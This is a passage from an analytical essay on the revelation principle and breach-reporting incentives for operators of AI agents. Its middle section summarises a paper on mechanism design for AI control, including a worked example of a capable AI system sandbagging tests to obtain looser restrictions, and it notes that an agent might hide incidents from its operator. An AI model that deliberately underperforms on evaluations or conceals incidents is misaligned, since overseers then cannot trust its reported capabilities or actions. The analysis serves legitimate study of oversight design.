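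This is mathematically sound, and Strausz proves that it works in general. But it is a rather strange reporting rule, because the authority would tell operators that admit to moderate breaches to hand in doctored logs. Like the mediator who files nothing on A's behalf after A has admitted a breach, the rule gets honest admissions by making the old deception part of the procedure.

Bull and Watson, whose 2007 paper Strausz discusses, study a more practical form of the idea, a three-stage procedure in which participants state their type, the designer replies and the participants then disclose evidence. A regulator that takes a short incident notice and then asks for particular logs follows the same steps. Bull and Watson also assume that only the holder of evidence can decide whether to show it, so a mechanism cannot dictate disclosure. Strausz accepts that compulsion may be inappropriate in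 some settings and mentions the right to remain silent. A designer can get around this problem if it has a "bad outcome", meaning one that hurts every type, and can attach it to any evidence it doesn't want to see. For most operators, a large fine would be such an outcome.

Finding the best mechanism is a harder problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard once the principle fails and the search can no longer be limited to honest direct mechanisms. In practice, this means no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is NP-hard even when there are only two possible outcomes and all participants want the same thing. Strausz's version of the principle doesn't remove the difficulty, because the authority still has to work out which evidence each type should present.

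### When lying is possible but costly

The cases so far assume that an operator can either tell a given lie with no effort or expense, or can't tell it at all. Tampering with logs more often takes time, skill and money. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) examines when the principle still holds if misreporting takes such resources, and Kephart's 2017 thesis of the same title gives the full results.

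The thesis opens with an example in which Pam is selling a crate of produce to Beth. The crate is fresh, decent or rotten, and Beth wants to accept it unless it is rotten. Pam gains 20 if Beth accepts. With dyes and scents, Pam can make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, or rotten produce look fresh for 30. If Beth accepts anything that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 to disguise a rotten crate. If Beth accepts only what looks fresh, Pam will spend 10 to disguise a decent crate but won't spend 30 to disguise a rotten one. The second rule therefore gets Beth every crate she wants and no rotten ones, and without payments between the two, no honest scheme does as well. Unlike in the three-grade example, the dishonesty also wastes money, because Pam has to buy the dye.

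Let m(t, t′) be the cost to type t of passing as t′, with honest reporting costing zero. Kephart's conditions depend on what is allowed to change when an honest scheme replaces a dishonest one. They apply to all types t, t′ and t″ with t ≠ t′.

| What the honest scheme may change | Condition for the principle to hold |
|---|---|
| Payments and participants' final gains | m(t, t″) ≤ m(t, t′) + m(t′, t″), or no chain of possible misreports leads from t′ back to t |
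| Payments, but not final gains | m(t, t″) ≤ m(t, t′) + m(t′, t″) |
| Final gains, but not payments | m(t, t′) ≥ m(t, t″) whenever t′ can report t″ at a finite cost |
| Neither | Every misreport is free or impossible, and the nesting condition holds |

The inequality in the first two rows is the triangle inequality, which requires a direct disguise to cost no more than the same disguise in two stages. Pam's dyes violate it, because making rotten produce look fresh costs 30 directly but only 20 in two steps of 10 each. When the conditions fail, a designer can't count on an honest scheme in every case, but one may still exist for a particular set of preferences. For example, Beth could pay Pam 10 for presenting a rotten crate as it is.

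The condition about chains is the most useful one for incident reporting. Suppose operators can make incidents look milder at some cost but can never make them look worse. No sequence of misreports then leads from a milder grade back to a more serious one, so the principle holds whatever the tampering costs are, provided that the authority can adjust payments. Kephart explains that the authority can pay operators of each type extra for being honest. This may tempt operators of other types to imitate them, so the authority has to pay those operators more too, and so on. The process works as long as it never returns to the type it started from, and one-way concealment rules out such a return.

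This also solves the three-grade problem, but the authority has to pay for it. Suppose that instead of charging 5, the authority orders the agent offline, which costs the operator 5. Under the dishonest scheme, it issues the order after any report of "severe" or "moderate". Under an honest scheme, it could issue the order only after a report of "severe" and pay the operator 5 in compensation. Operators with severe breaches would lose nothing by being honest, and those with moderate breaches couldn't claim the money because they have no logs of a severe breach. The authority would take the same agents offline as before but pay 5 for each. This doesn't help if the authority wants to make operators with severe breaches worse off, because compensation would cancel the charge.

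Many regulators cannot pay the companies they regulate and have a fixed scale of fines, so the third row probably describes them better. That row requires that, after a severe breach, passing as a moderate case take at least as much work as passing as clean. This seems unlikely, since removing more traces normally takes more work. A regulator with a fixed scale may therefore do better with a scheme that allows for some understatement than with any scheme that gets operators to report truthfully.

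### AI agents that can hide what they can do

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the concept of hard evidence to AI agents whose preferences and capabilities the designer doesn't know. The paper uses "preferences" as shorthand for whatever a system's choices consistently favour. An agent's type consists of the actions it can take, its preferences over outcomes, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the quality of the information it will receive before acting.

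The designer commits to a mechanism, and the agent reports a type. The mechanism then recommends a plan, and the agent receives private information and then acts. The agent's reward can depend on the report, the action and the state of the world.

A capable agent can deliberately fail a test that an incapable one cannot pass. Bergemann and colleagues represent this with a verification order, in which one type ranks at or above another if it can support every claim the other can. They assume the order is transitive, which amounts to Green and Laffont's nesting condition. They describe this structure as evidence in the form of certificates that an agent can withhold but not counterfeit.

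Since the agent acts after reporting, the designer needs both honesty and obedience. It isn't enough to check these one at a time, because an agent might misreport and then also disobey the instructions it gets. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation. In simplified form, with U for the agent's expected payoff including rewards, their incentive condition is

U(report t, follow the plan) ≥ U(report t′, do d),

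for every type t, every t′ in C(t) and every course of action d that type t can carry out.

Incident reporting has the same problem. Suppose A had a severe breach. The authority charges 1 for any report of a breach. It tells the operator to shut the agent down if the breach is severe and to patch it if the breach is moderate. It always checks shutdowns but seldom checks patches.

| A's choice after a severe breach | Charge | Cost of the work | Expected penalty | Total |
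|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report severe, shut down | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Report severe, keep running | 1 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| Report moderate, patch | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Report moderate, don't patch | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A loses if it reports honestly and then disobeys the repair order, or if it understates the breach and then obeys. It gains if it understates the breach and then disobeys. An authority that tested its reporting rules and its repair orders separately would therefore find nothing wrong with either.

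By Proposition 1 of the paper, a revelation principle for a single agent, the outcomes attainable with any mechanism in the framework are exactly those attainable with direct mechanisms in which the agent reports honestly, obeys and is never told to do something it can't do. In the proof, when the agent reports type t′, the direct mechanism computes the message that t′ would have sent under the original mechanism and generates the reply. It then recommends the actions that t′ would have taken after that reply, with the same rewards. A type t that can pass as t′ could also have sent that message and departed from those actions under the original mechanism, so it gains nothing by doing so now.

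That last step assumes that, in the old mechanism, any type that can pass as t′ can also send every message t′ can send. The three-grade scheme violates this assumption because severe cases can pass as moderate, and moderate cases can file "none", but severe cases cannot file "none". Proposition 1 does not cover such schemes, so it is consistent with Green and Laffont's counterexample.

Proposition 6 extends the result to several agents. A type then also includes what an agent believes about the others, what it believes about their beliefs, and so on. The agents report at the same time, and each receives its own plan in private. Their payoffs may depend on one another's actions, so the result can apply to operators whose AI agents share data. If operator A reported a breach, the mechanism could instruct operator B to replace its access keys without giving the reason. The agents don't have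 to start from the same beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues also show how a designer could score each agent's report against the others', which is relevant to the proposal to check operators against each other.

As in the standard theorem, honesty is one equilibrium but there may be others, and Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out collusion to future work. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle can hold in every environment only if the designer assumes participants will play the equilibrium the designer prefers, though in some settings unrestricted payments can make honesty the only equilibrium.

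### What one-way evidence can and cannot buy

Bergemann and colleagues give an example of sandbagging, in which a capable system underperforms on a test to get looser restrictions. The system observes a number between 0 and 1 and chooses an action. The designer wants the action to match the number, but the system aims too high by its bias, b. The system's capability, c, is the highest action it can take. The designer can cap the action. A designer who knew b and c would set the cap at 1 − b or c, whichever is lower.

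In one plotted case, bias grows with capability as b = 0.4c − 0.1. The ideal cap is 0.78 for a system with c = 0.8 and 0.70 for one with c = 1. The stronger system would pretend to be the weaker one to get the looser cap, so the designer can do no better than a single cap for all systems. In another case, bias falls with capability as b = 0.5 − 0.4c, and the ideal caps are 0.8 and 0.9. The stronger system now has no reason to hide its ability, and the weaker one cannot fake more ability than it has. Testing therefore gives the designer the same result as knowing each system's capability from the start.

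An operator with a breach is in the position of the stronger system, since it can pass as clean but a clean operator cannot pass as breached. Without audits or another source of information, it will report the breach only if it does at least as well by reporting as by looking clean. If operators that report nothing pay nothing, the authority therefore can't charge anything for a report. Hard evidence doesn't loosen this limit. To collect a charge, the authority still needs audits and must meet the condition r + d ≤ p(s + d).

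Hard evidence does prevent operators from inventing a breach to collect a payment for reporting it, if the authority pays only for reports with logs that nobody can forge. An operator could still leave an agent unprotected and wait for a real breach, so the payments would have to stay below what a breach costs the operator.

Bergemann and colleagues also give a test for whether a plan is achievable. In every cycle of types where each can pass as the next, the total gain from each type imitating the next must be zero or negative. When there are finitely many types, actions and signals, a computer can test a fixed plan quickly, but choosing the best plan is harder. If imitation only runs one way, there are no such cycles among different types, so suitable payments can make every type report honestly. This agrees with Kephart's condition about chains.

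### From AI agents to the companies that run them

The agents in this framework are AI systems, so it applies only by analogy to companies that hide breaches. It applies more directly to an operator and its own agent, which might hide an incident from the operator before the operator has anything to report.

The proofs apply to any participants, human or not, that have private information, stable preferences and a limited set of claims they can support. The assumption about preferences is arguably safer for companies than for people, since there is less doubt that a company tries to avoid losing money. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the framework to relationships that unfold over time and notes that the framework applies to other settings with similar features. Tian's version includes a revelation principle for participants who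 keep learning after their first report, as an operator does when it files an early notice and then investigates.

Some of the assumptions are much less plausible for companies than for AI agents. An AI agent that cannot solve a problem cannot fake the solution, but an operator with full control of its servers could write false logs. The assumption that operators cannot forge evidence therefore depends on the logging system, and it would be more credible if an outside party kept copies of the logs. The designer can also prevent an AI agent from taking an action by withholding permissions, whereas a regulator can only threaten a company that deletes its records. Rewards in training can be as large as the designer likes at no monetary cost, but an authority pays in money and can fine an operator no more than 12. The revelation principles still hold despite this last difference, because their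 proofs reuse whatever rewards the old mechanism had, but the limit on fines reduces the number of outcomes that any mechanism can achieve.

The extension needs the same assumption of commitment. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the designer fixes its rewards before the agent reports, which they compare to AI companies' published policies linking test results to restrictions on deployment. They cite work on when people will disclose evidence without such a promise, but their own model assumes one. An authority collecting logs would be especially tempted to break its promise, because an honest report from A would come with proof that the authority could use in court.

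## The objection that authorities cannot commit to their promises

Every scheme described so far relies on the authority keeping its word after a report arrives. Suppose A reports a serious breach and hands over its logs. The authority promised leniency to bring the report in, but once it has the logs, leniency towards A gains it nothing more. A full penalty would raise money, answer public anger and perhaps make other operators more careful. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent, meaning that it was the best plan when announced but is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

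An authority can break its promise without bad faith. The official who made it may have left, a prosecutor may never have agreed to it, or the breach may have harmed far more people than anyone knew when A reported it. If the authority promised to do nothing while B stayed exposed, breaking the promise would even be the decent thing to do. A's lawyers can foresee all this before A files anything and may well advise A to stay silent.

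### How much doubt a promise can survive

Let q be the probability A assigns to a broken promise, and L the extra loss A would then suffer. A reports if

r + d + qL ≤ p(s + d).

With the usual figures of d = 2, s = 12 and p = 0.25, and no reporting charge, concealing the breach costs A an average of 0.25 × (2 + 12) = 3.5. If a broken promise would cost A a further 3, and A puts the chance of one at q, reporting costs an average of 2 + 3q. A therefore reports only if q is one half or less.

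A charge for reporting reduces this margin. At r = 0.9, A reports only if q is at most 0.2. At r = 1.5, the most A would pay to an authority it trusted completely, any doubt stops A from reporting. Kaplow and Shavell's advice to set the charge at the limit therefore suits only an authority that everyone trusts completely. Better detection widens the margin again. If p were at least 5/14, or about 0.36, A would report even to an authority that was certain to break its promise, so the promise would no longer affect A's decision.

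### Audits that find nothing

The authority also has to carry out its threat to audit operators that report no breach. Those audits cost money and find nothing when the scheme works, so the authority has an incentive to stop them.

Suppose an audit costs 0.6 and always uncovers a concealed breach, nothing else does, and the authority values finding a breach at 12. One operator in five has had a breach. Filing a report is free, but a breached operator loses 2 if it reports and 14 if an audit finds a breach it concealed. If every breached operator reported, the authority would have no reason to audit the silent ones and would stop. Breached operators would then lose nothing by concealing, so they would all conceal. But if they all concealed, each audit would be worth 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 to the authority, more than the 0.6 it costs. The authority would then audit every silent operator, and every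 breached operator would report.

The equilibrium lies between these extremes. The authority will audit some silent operators and not others only if an audit is worth exactly what it costs. If μ is the chance that a silent operator has had a breach, this requires 12μ = 0.6, so μ = 0.05. Let x be the share of breached operators that conceal. Then

0.2x / (0.2x + 0.8) = 0.05,

which gives x = 0.04/0.19, or about 21%. Breached operators, in turn, will split between reporting and concealing only if the two cost the same. With an audit rate of a, that means 14a = 2, so the authority audits one silent operator in seven.

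| Among 1,000 operators | Authority bound to its audit rate | Authority free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches reported | 200 | 158 |
| Audits | 114 | 120 |
| Breaches found by audit | 0 | 6 |
| Breaches never found | 0 | 36 |

A larger fine would not reduce concealment unless the authority gained from it. The 21% depends only on the cost of an audit, the value the authority places on catching a concealed breach, and how common breaches are. If the fine doubled to 24 and the authority still valued a catch at 12, operators would conceal just as often. The authority would audit only one silent operator in 13, so more of the concealed breaches would go undetected. If the authority could commit to an audit rate, a larger fine would let it audit less without losing any reports.

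*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a principal that can also rewrite the terms of its contract with an agent whose production costs it doesn't know. The contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. Khalil found that the principal trades efficiency against noncompliance, and that it audits with a higher probability than it would if it could commit. In the example above, the fine and the charge are fixed, so a silent operator has a one in seven chance of being audited with or without commitment.

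One remedy is to let someone else decide whom to audit. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, considered a government that can commit only to the broad totals of its tax audits, because the public cannot verify in detail how it spends the audit budget. The government can achieve what full commitment would by handing control of the audits to a manager whose pay depends on those totals, but not by committing to the totals and keeping control itself. In the running example, an audit manager who valued each catch at 120 would think an audit worthwhile even if the chance of finding a breach were only 0.5%, and the share of breached operators that concealed would fall to about 2%. The authority would still have to resist overruling the manager when audits kept finding nothing.

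### What survives for a single operator

In the proof of the revelation principle, A reports its type instead of sending its old message, and the mediator then does whatever the old message would have triggered. An authority that cannot commit responds instead to what it has learned. If A's old message left some doubt about a breach and the new one removes it, the authority's response changes, and A may no longer want to be honest.

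In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, Bester and Strausz (2001) proved a weaker version of the revelation principle for a single agent. It covers efficient equilibria, meaning those where no other equilibrium gives the principal more while leaving every type of agent equally well off. For any such equilibrium of any mechanism, a direct mechanism has an equilibrium that gives each type of agent the same payoff and the principal at least as much. Telling the truth is one of the agent's best choices in that equilibrium, but the agent may not always choose it. The authority can therefore still just ask operators for their types, but it can't assume that they will always answer truthfully. The same is true in the audit example, where breached operators lose nothing by reporting, yet a fifth of them conceal.

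A second paper, *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003), gives an example in which some dishonesty helps the principal. An employer sets wages in advance for each answer a worker might give about their ability, but chooses the speed of work only after hearing the answer. Half of all workers are more able and half less able. At speed y, the employer gains 10y − y²/4 from a more able worker and 10y − y² from a less able one, before wages. Working at that speed costs the more able worker y²/6 and the less able one y²/5. With direct communication, the employer does best when less able workers tell the truth half the time. The first and last rows below follow from the same formulas.

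| Less able workers admit it | Speed after "less able" | Speed after "more able" | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 5 | 20 | 26.25 |
| Half the time | 5 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Never | – | 8 | 27.2 |

If everyone is honest, the employer knows which workers are more able and sets them a speed of 20, so it must offer a wage of 67.5 to get anyone to admit to being more able. If some of the workers who claim high ability are lying, the employer can't be sure who is more able. This uncertainty partly substitutes for a promise by keeping the speed it sets down to 10, and a wage of 20 is then enough.

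Bester and Strausz show that the employer can remain uncertain in this way even if workers report honestly. The workers report to a device that passes on an admission of low ability correctly half the time and garbles it the rest of the time. A well-designed device can also do strictly better than direct communication. *Mediated Audits* (Pollrich, 2015) applies the idea to audits by having the agent report to a mediator, who recommends whether the principal should audit.

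The same approach can fix the problem in the audit example. Suppose operators report to an independent desk, and the law exempts anyone who has told the desk the truth from the concealment penalty. All 200 breached operators admit their breaches. The desk forwards 194 of these admissions at once. It puts the other 6 operators on a list with 114 randomly chosen clean ones and recommends that the authority audit everyone on the list. The authority knows that 5% of the operators on the list have had a breach, so the audits are just worth their cost. A breached operator that lied to the desk would have a one-in-seven chance of being put on the list, for an expected loss of 2, so it would gain nothing by lying. The authority carries out the same 120 audits as before but now learns of every breach. The drawback is a delay in warning anyone about the six breaches on the list.

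*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2022) extends the revelation principle to a designer who can commit to the current period's mechanism but not to later ones. In an ordinary direct mechanism, the designer sees the agent's report and so learns its type. In Doval and Skreta's version, the agent reports its type in confidence, the mechanism outputs a public belief about that type, and the current outcome depends on the report only through that belief. The design therefore also determines how much the designer learns. Doval and Skreta prove that such mechanisms can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of the wider set of games they consider, with an agent that always takes part and tells the truth.

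The mechanism must satisfy the usual participation and truth-telling constraints. The announced beliefs must also average out to the designer's initial belief, and the designer's later choices must be best for it given what it has learned. The reporting desk works in a similar way. It leaves the authority certain of a breach at 194 operators, assigning a 5% chance of a breach to each of another 120, and certain that the remaining 686 are clean, which averages out to the original 20%.

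*Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (Doval and Skreta, 2020) describes the last constraint as a game that the seller plays against its later selves. The seller would like to hold its price, but after a refusal it will want to cut the price, and buyers know this. An authority faces a similar conflict because it wants reports today but will want to impose penalties once it has them.

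These results weaken the commitment assumption but do not remove it. Doval and Skreta's designer must still follow the current mechanism, so the desk must not reveal which operators on the list have confessed, even when the authority demands to know. An independent body that cannot impose fines would probably find this easier than a regulator.

### Two operators who both know something

The version of the revelation principle that survives with a single agent doesn't carry over to several agents. *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2000) showed that direct mechanisms may then be worse than other mechanisms. *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2007) sets out the counterexample. A principal chooses a number. If the first agent is of one type, the principal wants 0 and that agent wants 0.5; if it is of the other type, the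 principal wants 2 and the agent wants 1.5. The second agent has no private information and always wants 1. The principal and the first agent each lose the square of the distance between the chosen number and the one they want, and the second agent loses ten times the square of its own distance.

Suppose the first agent can name either type or give a vague answer, and is vague half the time. The principal picks 0 or 2 when the agent names a type and 1 when it is vague. The first agent ends up half a unit from its ideal whether it names its true type or is vague, so it is willing to do either. Naming the wrong type would leave it one and a half units away. On average, the principal loses 0.5 and the second agent loses 5. A direct mechanism allows only two messages, one for each type. If the first agent is honest, the second agent's loss rises to 10. If it gives no information, the principal's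 loss rises to 1. No equilibrium with two messages does at least as well for everyone as the one with three. Likewise, a form that lets A answer only "breach" or "no breach" may work less well than one that also lets A decline to answer.

Evans and Reiche found that payments made in advance can repair the result in this example. When the first agent gives no information, the principal and the second agent together lose 1 instead of 5.5, so the second agent can afford to compensate the principal. They proved that the repair works in general when only one agent has private information, but it fails when two do. In their example of that case, a mechanism with three messages for one agent and two for the other produces a total expected payoff of 13/8, which is more than any mechanism with two messages for each can produce. The second agent reveals its type only if the principal sometimes stays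 unsure about the first, and creating the right amount of uncertainty requires an extra message.

When an attack may have spread between A and B, each has private information. An authority that cannot commit therefore can't assume that the best scheme for them is direct, even if it allows for some untruthful answers. This makes a good scheme harder to find but doesn't show that none exists.

### When silence counts against the silent

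An authority may not need promises if other people punish silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described this mechanism, known as unravelling, in 1981. Suppose an inspector has given every operator a security grade from 1 (worst) to 10, with equal numbers at each grade, on a certificate that nobody can forge. If all operators hide their certificates, customers assume the average of 5.5, so operators graded 6 or above gain by showing theirs. The operators who stay silent now average 3, so those graded 4 and 5 disclose too. Operators graded 3 follow, then those graded 2, until the only ones left are those graded 1, who gain nothing by disclosing.

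Unravelling depends on everyone knowing that each operator has a certificate. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling is incomplete when the audience can't tell whether there is anything to disclose, because holders of bad news can pass for those with no news. This problem is severe in breach reporting because an operator with a breach has logs that prove it, but a clean operator has no document to prove that nothing happened.

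Suppose the disclosure cost of 2 comes entirely from customers, who know that one operator in five has had a breach. If nobody discloses, customers treat every operator as having a 20% chance of a breach and cut their business by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A breached operator then loses 0.4 by staying silent and 2 by disclosing. Clean operators also lose 0.4, so they would pay up to that much for credible proof that they were clean. If an inspector could supply that proof for less, clean operators would buy it, and customers would infer that silent operators had been breached. But a clean inspection is weaker evidence than a log of an intrusion, because inspectors miss breaches. Many operators also don't know for certain whether they have had one.

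### Evidence games, in which commitment adds nothing

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) allows for this kind of uncertainty and still finds a class of situations in which a principal gains nothing from commitment. In an evidence game, the agent holds some evidence and the principal chooses the agent's reward. The agent can show all its evidence or pass as a type with less, but it can't fabricate any. These possibilities satisfy Green and Laffont's nesting condition. Messages don't directly affect either side's payoff. Every type of agent wants the highest reward, while the principal's ideal reward depends on the agent's type. Whatever the principal believes about that type, its expected payoff rises with the reward up to a single best level, then falls. The principal chooses a definite reward, not a lottery.

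Such a game may have several equilibria, so Hart and colleagues consider those that lean towards the truth. In these equilibria, an agent reveals everything if withholding some of it would bring the same reward, and there is always a tiny chance that the whole truth comes out anyway. They prove that all these equilibria lead to the same outcome, and that this is the unique best outcome for a principal that commits in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein had shown earlier that a principal deciding whether to accept or reject could do as well without commitment in some equilibrium, but other equilibria could be worse.

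Their first example is a dean setting a professor's salary. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60, a quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so everyone who shows nothing gets 50, the average worth of that group. A dean who could commit to a policy might try rewarding professors for showing bad evidence, but would have to pay them at least as much as professors with no evidence, who are worth twice as much. The best policy with commitment therefore also pays 90 and 50.

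An operator with a breach is in the same position as the professor with bad evidence, so the earlier limit on hard evidence applies here too. Without audits, even an authority that can commit to its promises can't make that operator pay more than one with nothing to show.

Hart and colleagues also apply their result to the right to remain silent. They argue that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a refusal to give information, since a court that committed to the best rules in advance would draw the same inferences. By the same reasoning, if an operator is known to hold logs and refuses to hand them over, an authority should be free to count the refusal against the operator.

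Breach reporting probably belongs to the class if operators can conceal breaches only by withholding documents, the authority wants the penalty to fit the breach, reports stay confidential, and there are no audits. Audits take it out of the class because they give operators different preferences over the same treatment. If audits are accurate, a one-in-four chance of an audit lowers a breached operator's expected payoff by 3.5 and leaves a clean operator's unchanged. This difference is why a threat to audit silent operators can bring in reports, and also why the authority must be able to commit to the threat.

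Hart and colleagues use another example to show that commitment can help when preferences differ in this way. Half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the rest have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence now want a salary as close to 50 as possible, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, they hide their evidence and everyone gets 45. A dean who can commit offers 30 for bad evidence and 75 for none. Professors with bad evidence then reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean must pay 75 to people known to be worth 60, just as the authority must keep auditing operators it knows to be clean. A 2019 paper by Ben-Porath and colleagues, which Bergemann and colleagues cite, extends the no-commitment result to a broader class of problems.

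Breach reporting also differs from an evidence game because the authority wants the information for more than setting charges. Suppose there are no audits or disclosure costs, the authority thinks the right charge is 5 for a breached operator and 0 for a clean one, and its loss grows as the square of any error. Without commitment, it would charge 5 to any operator that produced logs of a breach, so breached operators hide them and everyone pays the average, 0.2 × 5 = 1. If the authority could commit to charging everyone 1 whatever they revealed, breached operators would have no reason to hide their logs. The charges are the same in both cases, as the theorem predicts, but with commitment the authority learns of every breach and can warn B.

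However, the authority may expose A by warning B, and then A's message is no longer free but carries the disclosure cost of 2. The authority could try to avoid this by leaving A's name out of the warning, but A would then have to trust the authority to keep the name secret.

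## The objection that the authority does not know what operators lose by reporting

The value of secrecy to A depends on what A would lose if its breach became known, which A can estimate far better than the authority can. Even an authority that everyone trusts has to choose a charge, and the most an operator will pay to report, ps − (1 − p)d, depends on its disclosure cost d.

The authority sets the concealment penalty s and can roughly estimate the detection probability p from its own audits. It has no comparable way to measure d, the operator's loss from reporting. Two operators with the same software and the same breach may lose very different amounts, depending on how easily their customers can leave and who is likely to sue.

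### One charge for operators with different losses

Suppose d is 0.5 for some operators, 2 for others and 6 for the rest, with p = 0.25 and s = 12 as before.

| Disclosure cost | Expected loss from concealing | Highest acceptable charge | Detection probability needed if reporting is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.125 | 2.625 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0.33 |

The negative charge means that the authority would have to pay operators in the last row 1.5 for each report. If it charges them nothing, they lose 6 by reporting and an average of 4.5 by concealing, so they conceal incidents.

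This also distorts the authority's picture of which operators have breaches. Suppose 300 operators have had breaches, 100 of each kind. Free reporting brings in 200 reports, and audits or outsiders find 25 of the 100 unreported breaches. The operators with the most to lose then account for a third of all breaches but only a ninth of those the authority knows about. These operators may well hold the most sensitive data, since their customers have the most reason to leave.

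### Asking operators for the figure

The revelation principle still applies when only the operator knows its disclosure cost d, because d can be treated as part of the operator's type. Suppose the authority asks each breached operator for its d and sets the charge at 2.625, 1.5 or −1.5 depending on the answer. Every operator will claim that its d is 6 and collect 1.5. If only the charge depends on the answer, operators will answer honestly only when the charge is the same for everyone. By the revelation principle, a more elaborate set of questions can't avoid this.

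The authority therefore has to pick a single charge, and the best one depends on how many operators of each kind there are. Replacing a charge of 1.5 with a payment of 1.5 costs the authority 3 for each operator that would have reported anyway and 1.5 for each new reporter. If 10 of every 100 breached operators have d = 6, the 10 extra reports cost 28.5 each, leaving aside any fines the authority would have collected. If 50 of every 100 do, the extra reports cost 4.5 each.

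The authority can't derive these proportions from the revelation principle, though audits help a little. At p = 0.25, an operator caught concealing a breach it could have reported without penalty probably stood to lose more than 4 by disclosing it, but the authority can't tell how much more.

Operators may know more about the distribution than the authority. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) describes the textbook solution for participants with a common prior, meaning the same initial probabilities for one another's types. The designer asks everyone for the prior, punishes them all if their answers differ, and otherwise runs the best mechanism for the prior they gave. This seems risky for incident reporting, because A and B would both like the authority to believe that disclosure costs are high. If they agreed on the same exaggerated figures, they would escape punishment and pay less. The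 paper also gives conditions under which a designer can do just as well without asking for the prior.

### Wilson's criticism

Robert Wilson made the general form of this objection in 1987. He thought game theory was good at analysing rules of trade that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. But he thought it went wrong when it also treated one person's probability estimates about another's preferences as common knowledge. Wilson wrote, "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality" (quoted in Bergemann and Morris, 2012, *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*). In a reporting scheme, the published penalties are common knowledge, but operators' guesses about what others would lose by reporting are not, and neither are their guesses about each other's guesses.

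Bergemann and Morris write that mechanisms that are optimal in theory depend on details no designer will have, so practitioners choose simpler rules that look worse. Their preferred remedy builds on John Harsanyi's insight from the 1960s that assuming less common knowledge amounts to allowing more types. Two operators with the same d but different beliefs about B would then count as different types.

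Some well-known results no longer hold when theorists do this. Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that a seller can sometimes capture all of the buyers' gains by exploiting the link between each buyer's valuation and that buyer's beliefs about the others. Zvika Neeman showed in 2004 that this method fails unless each set of beliefs goes with exactly one valuation. An authority using it would have to infer what A would lose by disclosing an incident from A's beliefs about B, which seems implausible. Fang and Morris (2006) found that if each bidder in an auction also gets a rough signal of the other's valuation, two standard auction formats no longer raise the same revenue, and neither always raises more.

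### Does sharing lead operators to spend less on security?

An authority may also be unsure which way an incentive works. Two early models of exchanges where firms share security information differ on whether sharing makes firms cut their own security spending.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms. Each firm's chance of a breach depends on its own security spending and on the part of the other's spending that reaches it through information sharing. In the simplest version, a dollar that reaches a firm this way protects it as much as a dollar of its own. Suppose firms A and B would each spend $6 alone, and an exchange makes each share half of what it learns. Each then spends $4 and is just as safe, because its own $4 plus half of the other's $4 provides as much security as $6 alone.

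A can do even better by breaking the agreement. If A shares nothing, B has to spend 6. Half of that still benefits A, so A can cut its own spending to 3. B gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms choose how much to share, and each sees the other's choice before deciding what to spend, neither will share anything.

Enforced sharing always lowers a firm's total expected costs in this model, but it can make a breach more likely. In one numerical example, a firm that would lose 100 from a breach cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 when it starts receiving information, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%.

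Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach the opposite conclusion about spending. In their model, two competitors first decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Customers have more confidence in a firm if they know it is learning from its competitor. When firm A shares, demand for firm B's product rises and B raises its price, which lets A charge more too. But A may lose customers if the information leaks. If one firm shares or invests more, the other does more of both, provided that losses from leaks start small and that one firm's investment doesn't take too many customers from the other. Firms also share more when their products are close substitutes, because they have more to gain from softening price competition.

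Much of the disagreement comes from what the models assume about customers. To study subtler obstacles to sharing, Gordon and colleagues deliberately assume that a firm's loss from a breach is fixed and that its profits don't depend on whether its competitor has had one. Gal-Or and Ghose say that the effect of security on demand is the main reason their results differ. The models also differ on outside information, which in the 2003 model makes a firm's next dollar of security spending less useful or leaves its value unchanged, and in the 2005 model makes further investment cheaper. Each conclusion therefore partly reflects an assumption that an authority would have to check for itself.

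For AI agents, the answer probably depends on who shares with whom. If A supplies software to B and they don't compete for customers, the effect on prices disappears and the free-riding model seems to fit better. Competing sellers of AI agents look more like Gal-Or and Ghose's firms, but those firms share only if the effect on demand is positive. If news of a breach at one seller made customers distrust AI agents in general, the effect could be negative, and then neither firm in the model shares anything.

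In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, A's leakage cost is lower when B shares too, because customers then have less reason to switch to B. This suggests that d depends on whether B reports. Suppose A's disclosure cost is 6 if it reports alone and 3 if B also reports. At p = 0.25, A will report without payment only if it expects B to report. An authority that measured d while no one was reporting would wrongly conclude that A would never report without payment.

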